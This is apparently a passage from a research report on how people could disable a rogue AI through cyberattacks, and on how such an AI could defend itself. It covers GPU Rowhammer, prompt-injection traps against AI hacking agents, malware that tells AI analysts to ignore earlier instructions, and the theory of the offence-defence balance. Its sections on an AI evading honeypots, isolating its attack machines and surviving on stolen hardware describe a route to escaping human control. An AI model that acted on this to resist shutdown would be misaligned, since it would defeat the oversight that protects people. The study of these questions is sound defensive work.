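The second attack targets memory chips, which store each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a tiny electric charge. Reading one row very rapidly can make charge leak from the next row and flip a bit there, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had studied it for years in ordinary computer memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it in a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000.

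One flipped bit can sharply reduce a model's accuracy because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format works like scientific notation, with five of the bits giving the power of two. Flipping the highest of those five bits in an ordinary weight smaller than 1 multiplies it by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can dominate the calculations that depend on it. Lin and colleagues tested five image-recognition models and found that a single flip cut their accuracy by 56 to 80 percent.

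Those models are small and old compared with today's language models, so one flip might do less damage to a larger system. The attack required Lin and colleagues to run their own program on the same graphics processor as the victim, with the victim's data in the same part of memory. They assumed that error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits, was switched off. Some cloud customers switch it off because on this kind of processor it can slow work and takes up memory.

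Error correction may not remain a sufficient defense. *GPUThor* (2026) says it was enough against four earlier attacks of this kind because they flipped so few bits, and presents a stronger attack aimed at graphics processors with error correction switched on. One of the four earlier attacks, GPUBreach, had already used flipped bits to gain control of the whole system, which would be more useful against a rogue AI than corrupting its answers.

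An AI that owned its data centre could refuse to let strangers run programs on its processors. On rented or stolen cloud machines, it might have to share hardware with strangers' programs and be unable to change the memory settings. It could still recover if it compared the weights in memory with a clean copy on disk and reloaded them after any change. The model's intelligence would help only if the model still worked well enough to notice the damage, so the check would have to be an ordinary program outside the model.

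### Conditions that a capable AI could take away

The attackers in these studies could try as often as they liked, and nobody attacked them back. Their target usually stayed the same, and they could usually examine or copy it. Real attackers could not count on any of these advantages against an AI that monitors its machines and repairs itself.

Unlimited attempts matter most when each one is unlikely to work. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure alerts the AI with probability $d$, after which it closes off the attack for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

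$$\frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 1 percent and no monitoring, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If the AI detects 5 percent of failures, the chance of success falls to about 17 percent, and if it detects half, to 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even poor monitoring would remove most of the advantage of persistence.

Attackers can avoid the problem by practising on a copy, as Wang and colleagues did. If an AI escaped, its developer would normally still have the original weights and could test inputs on them in private for months. This would help less if the AI kept changing, as with the rehearsals in Core War, and the developer could not learn from the copy which operating system or monitoring programs the AI was now using.

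The Go attack was much weaker when the attacker had not trained against a copy of its target. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1 percent of games against a different program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against another, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero because he understood the trick and could adapt it. A human or AI attacker who knew why an attack worked might therefore succeed without a copy of the target, if the target shared the weakness.

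KataGo also used the same network in its thousandth game against the attacker as in its first. An AI that could learn from its losses would not lose the same way a thousand times, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attack is still developing. How quickly such an AI could fix a weakness depends on where the weakness lies. The rule against early passing fixed one problem immediately, but KataGo needed months of training before it could reliably beat the original ring attacker. An AI would need a lot of computing power to retrain its own weights, and it might have to keep operating with the flaw in the meantime.

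Changing the software doesn't guarantee safety either. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents to attack and repair software in turn. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and got in another way. The rounds came from continuing contests, so they aren't independent trials. The attackers could also study the repairs, which a rogue AI would have no reason to publish. Even so, the result suggests that an AI wouldn't necessarily be safe after repairing the flaw behind the first attack.

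KataGo could not retaliate, because it could only place stones or pass. A rogue AI might trace an attack, break into the attackers' computers or destroy the machines they practised on. The attackers could protect their practice machines by keeping them off the internet, but the attack would still have to reach the AI.

The AI would gain less from capturing an adversarial input than from capturing a worm. The ring trick beats Go programs, but a human novice easily defeats it. A phrase that triggers a poisoned model does nothing to a person or an ordinary server. The AI could use such an input, or one of the prompt injections that defenders now set as traps for AI attackers, only against other AI systems with the same weakness. That would still be a serious danger to defenders who relied on a copy of the same model.

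## Traps that defenders set for AI attackers, 2024–2026

An AI agent that breaks into computers has to read the replies its target sends, much as KataGo had to respond to every stone its attacker played. Suppose an agent knows only the address of the library's reservation server and tries to break in. It checks which services are running, tries a password, and uses each reply to help choose its next step. The library controls the server, so it can decide what those replies contain.

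A language model receives its operator's orders and the server's replies as one sequence of text. Training teaches it to obey the orders and treat the replies as information, but in most agents no other software enforces this distinction. If a reply contains the sentence "the real database is on the other server, so log in there next", the agent may obey as though its operator had written it. This is called prompt injection. It is usually a danger to people who run AI agents, but defenders can use it against attackers who run them. Defenders can also plant false facts, such as a list of fake passwords, which mislead the agent without giving it any orders.

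### Mantis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used prompt injection to build a defence called Mantis. It runs alongside a server's real services and works in four steps:

1. It offers decoys, which are fake services with obvious flaws, such as a file server that lets anybody in.
2. It waits until a visitor exploits a decoy. An honest user has little reason to do that, so Mantis treats it as a sign of an attack.
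3. It adds text to the decoy's next reply. The agent receives this text, but a person looking at the same reply on a screen would not see it.
4. The text leads the agent either to waste its effort (passive defence) or to expose its own computer (active defence).

The researchers found that text congratulating the agent on its progress and offering a next step worked better than an order to ignore previous instructions. Agents were also easier to steer once they had broken into something.

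The passive defence leads the agent into a "tarpit", an endless fake file system. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates more folders with names that suggest passwords or backups. None of the agents in the tests turned back, even when Mantis listed thousands of folders at once, which would make a person suspicious. Their operators paid for all the text the model had to read. The active defence gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender remote control of the computer the agent is working from.

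Pasquini and his co-authors tested Mantis on three attacking agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. The main results cover 45 combinations of agent, model, target, decoy and defence, with ten runs of each. Mantis succeeded in about 95 percent of runs, and the attackers succeeded in less than 3 percent. Without Mantis, the agents had succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the combination. Smaller tests with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave similar results.

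Hack The Box rates all three machines "very easy". The researchers chose them because the agents failed on harder machines even without Mantis, so failures there would not have shown that the defence worked. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the other three appeared during 2024, so all four are now roughly two to three and a half years old.

Mantis failed mainly when the attacker was clumsy. One decoy, a fake login page, required a correctly written attack, and an agent that kept getting it wrong sometimes gave up and tried a real service. A more skilled agent would have broken into the decoy at once and received the planted text. Hacking skill alone therefore doesn't protect an agent from this kind of trap, and the agent also has to be suspicious when a break-in is too easy.

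### Other early traps

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) presented a broader set of defences called CHeaT. CHeaT hides valuable data, plants fake credentials and leads agents into loops. It exploits models' biases, their limited memory and the way they break text into tokens. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, report that CHeaT protected all eleven practice machines in its tests and that most of its techniques needed no prompt injection. CHeaT can also make an agent report false findings to its operator, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), so the deception may continue to do harm after the attack ends.

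To find out how many such agents there were, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet as honeypots. These machines have no real users, so any visitor is suspect. Palisade used planted instructions and the timing of visitors' replies to help distinguish AI agents from ordinary attack programs. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) reports 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents in about three months, or about one in a million. Defenders had almost no AI agents to catch at the time, though real intrusions run by AI agents have since become a serious concern.

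Mantis and CHeaT protect a target, while researchers at the security company Alias Robotics worked on protecting the agent. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Rynning and Pornillos showed that a malicious web server could use text in its replies to hijack the company's security agent, CAI. They then added several layers of protection to CAI, which other researchers tested the following year.

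### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Attackers have tried the same trick on defenders. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample that its author had named Skynet. It contained a message telling any AI that analysed its code to ignore earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished, so its failure is weak evidence about what a careful author could do.

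This matters for the claim that a rogue AI would capture a virus and take it apart. The AI would probably begin by having a model read the code, and the virus's makers could write the code to mislead that model. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) report in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* that they could disguise harmful functions in a program so that leading models usually missed them, even when inspecting the program directly. An AI that relied on such a reading without first running the virus on an isolated machine might itself install the attackers' code.

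### Tests on 2026 models

Pasquini and Reworr, who had each worked on one of the first traps, later tested whether injected instructions still worked. In *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), five recent models, including Claude Opus 5, attacked a server containing a well-known published injection that asked each agent to report which model it was. None gave its real name in 30 runs, and all five models recognised the injection during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs the researchers checked for this, the agent went on to call the whole server a trap.

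Resistance to crude injections seems to have improved since 2024, though Mantis tailored its text to the attack, while this test used a generic message. Even after recognising the injection, the agents sent reports 27 times to the address it gave, with blank entries or false names, and continued their attacks.

The researchers had far more success when they built the question into the service. Their server required visitors to state a model name before it opened a connection, as though this were an ordinary technical setting. The agent gave its real name in 14 of 15 runs, and no agent treated the request as hostile during the attack. The researchers could also recognise a model by its writing style. When they ordered agents to lie about their identity, the agents gave the false name in 92 percent of runs, but the researchers could still identify the right model in 77 percent.

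Identifying the model doesn't stop an attack. It could, however, tell defenders which model to practise on, as the Go attackers practised on KataGo.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tried to obtain the API key that an attacking agent uses to reach its model. A fake part of a website displayed a claim that visitors needed such a key for privileged access, and the bait became more enticing as the agent pursued it. The researchers tested eight agents, each with two models and three runs per model. In nine of the 48 runs, the agent gave up a key. The share of runs in which the agent broke into the real part of the site fell from 96 to 79 percent.

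All nine keys came from two agents running DeepSeek models, and the cheaper Flash model gave up twice as many as the Pro model. One of the agents, CAI, lost its key in five of six runs even though its model was instructed to check replies for malicious content. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 never gave up a key in 18 runs, usually because they recognised the request as an attempt to steal one. Another agent, Strix, could not have handed over its key even if the model had been deceived, because its hacking tools ran in a closed environment with no access to the key.

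Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues examined twelve hacking agents and seven language models, and report getting agents to run the defender's code almost every time, even with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They placed the agents in misleading situations instead of injecting explicit orders. In ten of the twelve agents, weak separation between components then let the researchers take over the operator's own computer. Opus 4.8 had refused to hand over a key in another study but ran hostile code in this one, most likely because a request for a secret looks suspicious in itself, whereas running an unfamiliar program is a normal part of the agent's work.

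### A trap that moves the attacker

A defender can also let the attack succeed somewhere harmless. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read each web application's code and planned suitable decoys before any attack began. When a visitor used a fake password or touched a decoy, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The planning cost about two dollars per application.

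| Attacker | Applications | Real break-ins without the trap | Real break-ins with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used in developing the trap | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies adopted within weeks of its release in July 2026. In about half of its runs against the trap, its exploit worked on the copy of the application. Once the router has identified an attacker, even a perfect exploit reaches only the copy, so the trap doesn't need to make the agent worse at hacking or persuade it to obey. But an attacker that succeeds before touching a decoy has already reached the real application, and one that returned under a new identity would start again as an unknown visitor.

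Roh and colleagues had told the attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly identified one decoy but presented another as real.

Agents recognise decoys much better when told what to look for. Cordeiro and colleagues ran the same attacking program with two sets of instructions, one of which included known signs of common honeypots and a rule for interpreting them. The program identified 19 percent of the honeypots without this help and 97 percent with it. The signs appeared about equally often in both cases, so without help the models usually had the evidence but didn't identify the honeypot. However, the researchers had supplied the identifying marks of the same honeypots used in the test, so the 97 percent doesn't show how well an agent would recognise a newly designed decoy.

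Honeypots can have vulnerabilities too. Cordeiro and colleagues found a way to freeze one type without leaving a record in its log, and a way to cause another type to report false data. A defender who relied on either could believe the trap was still working after an AI had disabled or corrupted it.

### The law and the risk to bystanders

A tarpit or an isolated copy runs on the defender's own machines, which raises few legal problems, but taking control of the attacker's computer can be illegal. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids people to enter or damage someone else's computer without permission. It exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but not victims of an attack. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 contains similar offences. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have allowed victims to enter an attacker's computer to identify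 or disrupt the attacker, but Congress did not pass it.

Using Mantis this way is legally risky even if the attacker's agent runs the command itself and the defender never breaks in, because the American law also covers sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer without permission. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledged the legal and ethical concerns and kept their experiments on isolated machines.

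Attackers often send their traffic through other people's computers to hide its origin, so striking back at the address in the server's log could hit a hospital or school whose machine is only a relay. Planted text avoids part of this problem, because it travels back through the relay and takes effect where the agent runs its commands. But that computer may be hijacked too. If a rogue AI were running on innocent people's servers, a defender who took control of them could interrupt whatever else they were doing. A captured API key could also belong to another victim. Reporting the key to the company that issued it would be safer than using it, and might cut the agent off from its model.

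Harmless AI agents can also trigger these traps. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key to a database, but the agent used a planted key it found instead, and the system locked it out for 15 minutes. If the trap had been designed to counterattack, it would have attacked a customer.

Ghifiardi's main experiment also raises doubts about how much traps add to ordinary repairs. A small model stole records in all 20 sessions when a real key was exposed, and in none after the defender removed the key. Replacing the real key with a fake one had no further effect on thefts, though it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The experiment used one simple target and a model far weaker than current leading ones, so it provides little evidence about attackers who can find flaws that the defender has missed.

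### Attackers more capable than the trap's author

Traps that rely on crude injected instructions probably would not work against a much more capable attacker. Leading models already recognise such instructions, and developers have a commercial reason to keep making models more resistant, because the same weakness endangers ordinary users.

False facts are harder to defeat by intelligence alone. If an isolated copy answers exactly as the real application would, the attacker can't tell from the replies which one it has reached, however clever it is. It would need outside information, such as an earlier recording or a second route into the system. The defender knows which parts are false, and that advantage doesn't depend on being the better programmer. It lasts only while the design stays secret and the copy has no telltale errors, which a more capable AI would be better at finding.

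None of these experiments tested a highly capable attacker against a much weaker trap designer. In the main test by Roh and colleagues, Opus 4.8 was the attacker and also planned the decoys. ARTEX ran on a weaker model than the one that planned the defence. Experiments with a strong attacker and decoys planned by an older model would test more directly whether traps can stop a more capable AI.

For detection, a trap does not have to work often. Suppose an AI recognises 97 percent of decoys, meets one on each of 100 servers, and makes its mistakes independently. The chance that it avoids them all is

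$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05.$$

An AI attacker would set off at least one alarm about 95 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent. In practice they would not be, because an AI that understood a trap's design could recognise every copy of it. Even so, avoiding many different traps is harder than avoiding any one of them.

Stopping the AI is harder than detecting it. An AI could attack from a disposable machine that held no keys and had no route back to its main servers. Similar separation protected Strix. The AI could also have a copy without tools read suspicious replies and pass on only the facts it needed. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues recommend that designers assume the model will behave maliciously and limit what it can reach. A rogue AI could follow the same advice, and would then lose only one replaceable machine to a successful counterattack.

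All these traps also depend on the AI coming to the defender. An AI that stayed on its own servers and didn't break into other systems would never log in to a decoy. Its opponents could reach it with planted text only if they knew which web pages, messages or data it was reading.

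## Whether greater capability favours attack or defence in theory

### No scanner can be perfect

An AI that stays on its own servers avoids most traps, but it still has to decide which incoming programs are safe to run. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that nobody, however capable, can write a scanner that recognises every virus and never mistakes a harmless program for one.

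Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, counts a program as a virus only if it infects other programs. His proof assumes that a perfect scanner exists and derives a contradiction:

1. The scanner can examine any program. It always finishes, and it always correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. An attacker writes a program that contains a copy of the scanner and runs it on the program itself.
3. If the scanner answers "virus", the program does nothing. It infects no other program, so it is not a virus and the scanner was wrong.
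4. If the scanner answers "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is a virus, and the scanner was wrong again.

Mathematicians call such a question undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. The proof makes no assumption about who wrote the scanner, so it also applies to one written by a superintelligent AI. Watching what programs do instead of reading their code doesn't avoid the problem.

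The proof doesn't rule out very good scanners, because a scanner could fail on the attacker's specially built program and still be right about nearly everything else. Cohen points out that a defender can write a check to catch any particular virus, though an attacker can then write a virus that evades that check. One of his example viruses marks the files it has infected with the line "1234567". A scanner that looks for this line will catch the virus until the attacker learns of the check and changes the line to "123456".

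Much therefore depends on what each side knows about the other. The program in the proof has to contain the scanner it defeats. Malware writers can buy commercial antivirus software and test their code against it, but they would have to steal or guess a rogue AI's scanner.

A defender can also accept false alarms by running only programs on an approved list, which blocks every unknown virus but also every useful unknown program. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, although he thought it unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work. An AI that needed only a few dozen programs might lose very little by using an approved list, but the list would not protect it if an approved program had a flaw like the one in the library's reservation form. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't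 mean hopeless", and defenders have to aim for what works well in practice.

### The proof about containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the same kind of argument to AI. It starts from Alan Turing's 1930s result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

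Alfonseca and his co-authors conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence by predicting harm and stepping in only when necessary. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and show that no checker can always tell whether a program will do harm. For any program, someone could build a larger one that runs it in isolation and then harms people. The larger program does harm only if the original one finishes, so a checker that could always predict harm could also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

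The theorem is much narrower than the Max Planck Society's announcement, which presented it as proof that controlling a superintelligent AI would be fundamentally impossible. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right about a particular AI, or one that blocks any program it can't confirm is safe. A cautious checker could run each program in isolation for up to an hour and reject any that hadn't finished. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would always reach a decision.

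Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection. They note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence. They may well be right, but their doubt is a judgement about how such an AI might behave and doesn't follow from the theorem.

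One of their examples has since shown that a particular case can be settled even when the general problem can't. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes the most marks for its size before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2016 about 40 programs of one small size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every program of that size with a computer-checked proof.

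The containment theorem also has little bearing on using a virus to stop an AI, because a virus that erases every disk it reaches doesn't have to predict whether the AI would do harm. Undecidability limits attackers too. Rice's theorem, a related result, extends it to every non-trivial question about what programs do, so no attacker can have a tool that finds all the flaws in all software. Since neither side can be perfect, the outcome depends on the resources each needs to do well enough.

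### What an attack costs and what it is worth

The offence-defence balance is the ratio of the cost of a successful attack to the cost of preventing one. If a defence costs one million dollars and overcoming it costs three million, the ratio is 3 to 1, which favours the defender. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance exists only for a specific operation between specific opponents, whereas many policymakers believe that computer security favours attackers in general. She also thinks costs alone are an incomplete measure, so she compares each side's benefits minus its costs.

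Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges. In her *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she gives order-of-magnitude estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran spent tens of millions. Both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at around ten billion dollars a year, so these costs were unlikely to determine what either side did.

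According to Slayton, the main expense was gathering intelligence. The attackers needed to know the detailed methods and settings that controlled pressure in the centrifuges, which engineers tend to share by word of mouth. Breaking into an office network costs far less. Wrecking one computer running an AI would be more like the office break-in, but removing every copy would again require expensive intelligence gathering, because the attackers would have to find out where the copies were and what software each ran on.

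Holding such a weapon in reserve also costs money, because software updates keep fixing the flaws it uses. RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost between 125 and 375 million dollars over five years, or roughly 5 to 15 million per weapon per year. A large government could afford this, and the cost is trivial compared with the damage a rogue AI might do.

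Slayton attributes attackers' frequent success to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. In a large system, the defender is unlikely to find every flaw before an attacker finds one. But the defender has full access to its own system, and a well-run organisation can check for common errors, scan continually and install updates promptly. On Slayton's account, an AI that ran its own machines this way would improve defence more than better code would, because it would remove the main reason defence has failed so often.

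It is difficult to quantify the balance between attack and defence. Slayton once asked an organiser of a hacking exercise run by the US National Security Agency how many attempts a successful break-in takes. He told her that nobody had recorded this because doing so would have distracted the participants. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the net advantage to attack or defence will vary from one AI tool to another, and that decisions about research and deployment can shape it.

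### Why growth may help attackers before it helps defenders

If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, who gains? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the answer changes as the effort grows. In their model, a system has $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds $D$, each at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

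$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}.$$

Suppose the system has ten flaws and both sides always find the same number. The last column, which is not part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | more than 99% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
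| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. The enemy will go through any gap, so finishing the second half adds far more protection than building the first.

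The expected number of usable flaws starts to fall at the halfway point, but the last column shows that an attacker who needs only one is still very likely to have it until the defender has found all ten. Even a much less capable attacker can have a fair chance when there are many flaws. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 990 while the attacker finds 50, the attacker has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed.

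That calculation assumes all flaws are equally hard to find. But the ten that a very capable defender missed would probably be among the hardest, so a weaker attacker would be unlikely to find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis supports this. They find that the defender does better the more the two sides' discoveries overlap, and they suggest that highly optimised tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than people do today.

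Two sides that search for flaws in different ways will find fewer of the same ones. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report on secret flaws, Ablon and Bogart (2017) note that fuzzing often finds different flaws from those people find by reading code. People attacking an AI would therefore gain more from an unusual search method, like the one that exposed KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, than from a weaker version of the AI's own method.

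The model also leaves out the new flaws that come with added code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive long-run advantage only if they can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

### Whether flaws run out

An article in War on the Rocks takes the argument to its conclusion, in which the defender eventually finds every flaw and the attacker has none left to exploit. How soon that could happen depends on how many flaws there are. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. A system of ten million lines would therefore still contain 300 to 20,000 mistakes after review, though many of them would be useless to an attacker.

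Two studies from the 2000s reached different conclusions about whether fixing flaws makes a noticeable difference. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that it might not, because he could not rule out that people went on finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years. As Garfinkel and Dafoe report, he also thought an attacker was unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so fixing it would deprive attackers of little. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They found that the older code improved, because people reported flaws in it less and less often. The improvement was slow, and half of the flaws reported in that code had survived for at least 2.6 years.

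OpenBSD is probably the better guide to how a careful defender would fare, since its developers were trying hard to remove flaws. An AI could go further and stop adding features to its own machines, so that the number of flaws could only fall.

How long a single flaw stays secret matters more to attackers. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the group discovered the flaw. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to write the exploit.

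If a share $r$ of secret flaws becomes known each year, a flaw stays secret for two years with probability $(1-r)^2$. The table compares four assumptions. The rows based on an average life assume a constant risk of discovery.

| Assumption | Chance that a flaw lasts two years |
|---|---|
| 5.7% become known each year | 89% |
| Average life of 6.9 years | 75% |
| 57% become known each year, ten times the first rate | 18% |
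| Average life of one year | 14% |

The 89 percent is probably too high even for the years RAND studied, because a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half. The one-year average comes from Brown of Exodus, a company that has supplied exploits to the police. He disputed RAND's figure in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying that in his experience exploits lasted between one month and three years. He and RAND looked at different collections. RAND also found that exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted much less time, 1.4 years on average.

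Nobody knows whether AI will raise the rate of discovery tenfold. If it does, attackers can compensate by keeping several flaws in reserve. With five independent flaws, each with an 18 percent chance of lasting two years, the chance that at least one remains is 64 percent. But many attacks need a series of flaws, one to get in and others to gain control, and faster discovery would hurt these attacks far more than simple ones. If an attack depends on three such flaws, the chance that all three last two years is only 0.6 percent, compared with 70 percent at the older rate.

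Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's numbers are also limited to flaws that became public, and leave out any that a rival found and kept secret. A rogue AI would be such a rival, since it could find a flaw, fix it on its own machines and tell nobody. Its attackers could not test their exploit on those machines without risking exposure, so they might not learn that it had stopped working until they used it.

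### Proving that software has no flaws

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a program has no flaws left, which searching for flaws can never do. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. They then prove that the program meets it for every possible input, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. For the library's form, the specification could require that every name stay within the memory set aside for it. The proof would cover names of every length, whereas a tester might try only a few, such as names of 101 or 5,000 characters.

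This doesn't conflict with the results of Turing and Cohen, who showed that no single method works for every program. An engineer needs to prove something about only one program and can write it to make the proof easier. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification for containing a superintelligence because it works only on restricted classes of programs and inputs. That is a reasonable objection to proving that the AI itself is harmless, but the operating system underneath the AI is a much more ordinary program, and engineers have already verified the kernel of one.

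seL4 is a small kernel that keeps the other programs on a computer apart. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that its 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. The work took about 20 person-years and roughly 200,000 lines of proof. At the same rate, a system of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. Engineers therefore verify a small kernel and use it to confine the unverified programs around it, so that an attacker who takes over one program can't reach the rest.

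DARPA tested the approach in a programme called HACMS. Engineers rebuilt part of the software of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, on seL4. In 2015 professional hackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and failed to break into the rest in six weeks. The test is good evidence that confinement can hold against skilled people, although governments might spend much longer than six weeks preparing an attack on an AI.

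AI could reduce the work needed to produce such proofs. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27 percent in Lean, where they had to supply more of it themselves. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Most of these programs were far smaller than a kernel, and the results date from 2025.

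Proofs about software give a capable defender an advantage that the attacker can't match. If a proof correctly rules out a kind of flaw, no attacker can find one, not even another superintelligence. The defender doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a small program can check it.

However, the proof doesn't rule out attacks that the specification allows. In 1984, Cohen experimented on a computer that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules, a formal policy for protecting military secrets that lets information move up to people with higher clearance but not down. He had never used that kind of computer, but after 26 hours on it he had a virus that moved from a lower security level to a higher one. He had not exploited any mistake in the system, because the rules allowed the virus to move up.

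A proof about a program's source code holds for the running program only if the compiler, which translates one into the other, works correctly. Cohen describes a compiler whose author had modified it to add a secret entrance whenever it compiled the login program, and to add the same modification to new versions of itself. Reading every line of the login program's source code would not have revealed the entrance. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

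Most proofs do not cover stolen passwords, people who can be bribed or deceived, or hardware faults such as the bit flips caused by Rowhammer. A verified system will correctly admit anyone who presents the right password. No one has written a specification for the AI model itself that would exclude every input capable of misleading it. If a planted message fooled the model, a verified kernel could confine the damage but would not prevent the deception.

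### An AI in a data centre and an AI on stolen machines

An AI with a data centre and an owner who protects it could use nearly all of these defences. It could run only approved programs, stop adding features, search its own code for flaws with full access, and verify the most exposed parts. Each of these works better as the AI becomes more capable. Attackers would do best soon after the conflict began, while the machines still ran ordinary software and the AI had not yet fixed the flaws that only the attackers knew about. After a year of repairs, they might have to attack through hardware, suppliers, passwords and the weaknesses of the model itself.

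A more capable AI does not automatically have the advantage, because defending itself takes computing power and time that it could use for its other goals. It also has to change working systems without breaking them. Mechanical Phish lost the Cyber Grand Challenge because it failed to do this.

An AI on stolen machines would have far less control over their software. The owners would keep installing new programs, each with new flaws. Replacing an operating system with a verified one would probably attract the owners' attention, and much of the software people use would not run on it. So even a very capable AI could remain in the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where more searching for flaws by both sides helps the attacker.

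But the variety of stolen machines would also help the AI survive. Cohen thought defenders should use a range of defences, since a virus that defeats one may fail against another. If the AI had copies on 20 unrelated systems, attackers with a 90 percent chance of holding a working exploit for each would have about a 12 percent chance of being able to disable them all.

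## AI systems that find software flaws: who gained in 2025 and 2026

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching for flaws can help attackers first and defenders later, but the model can't show which stage real software has reached. Researchers could begin to measure this in 2026. AI systems had become good enough at finding flaws to change the number that the largest software companies published each month, and one developer had given its best system to some companies and withheld it from others.

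### The rise in ability

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models' success rate on these exercises rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November.

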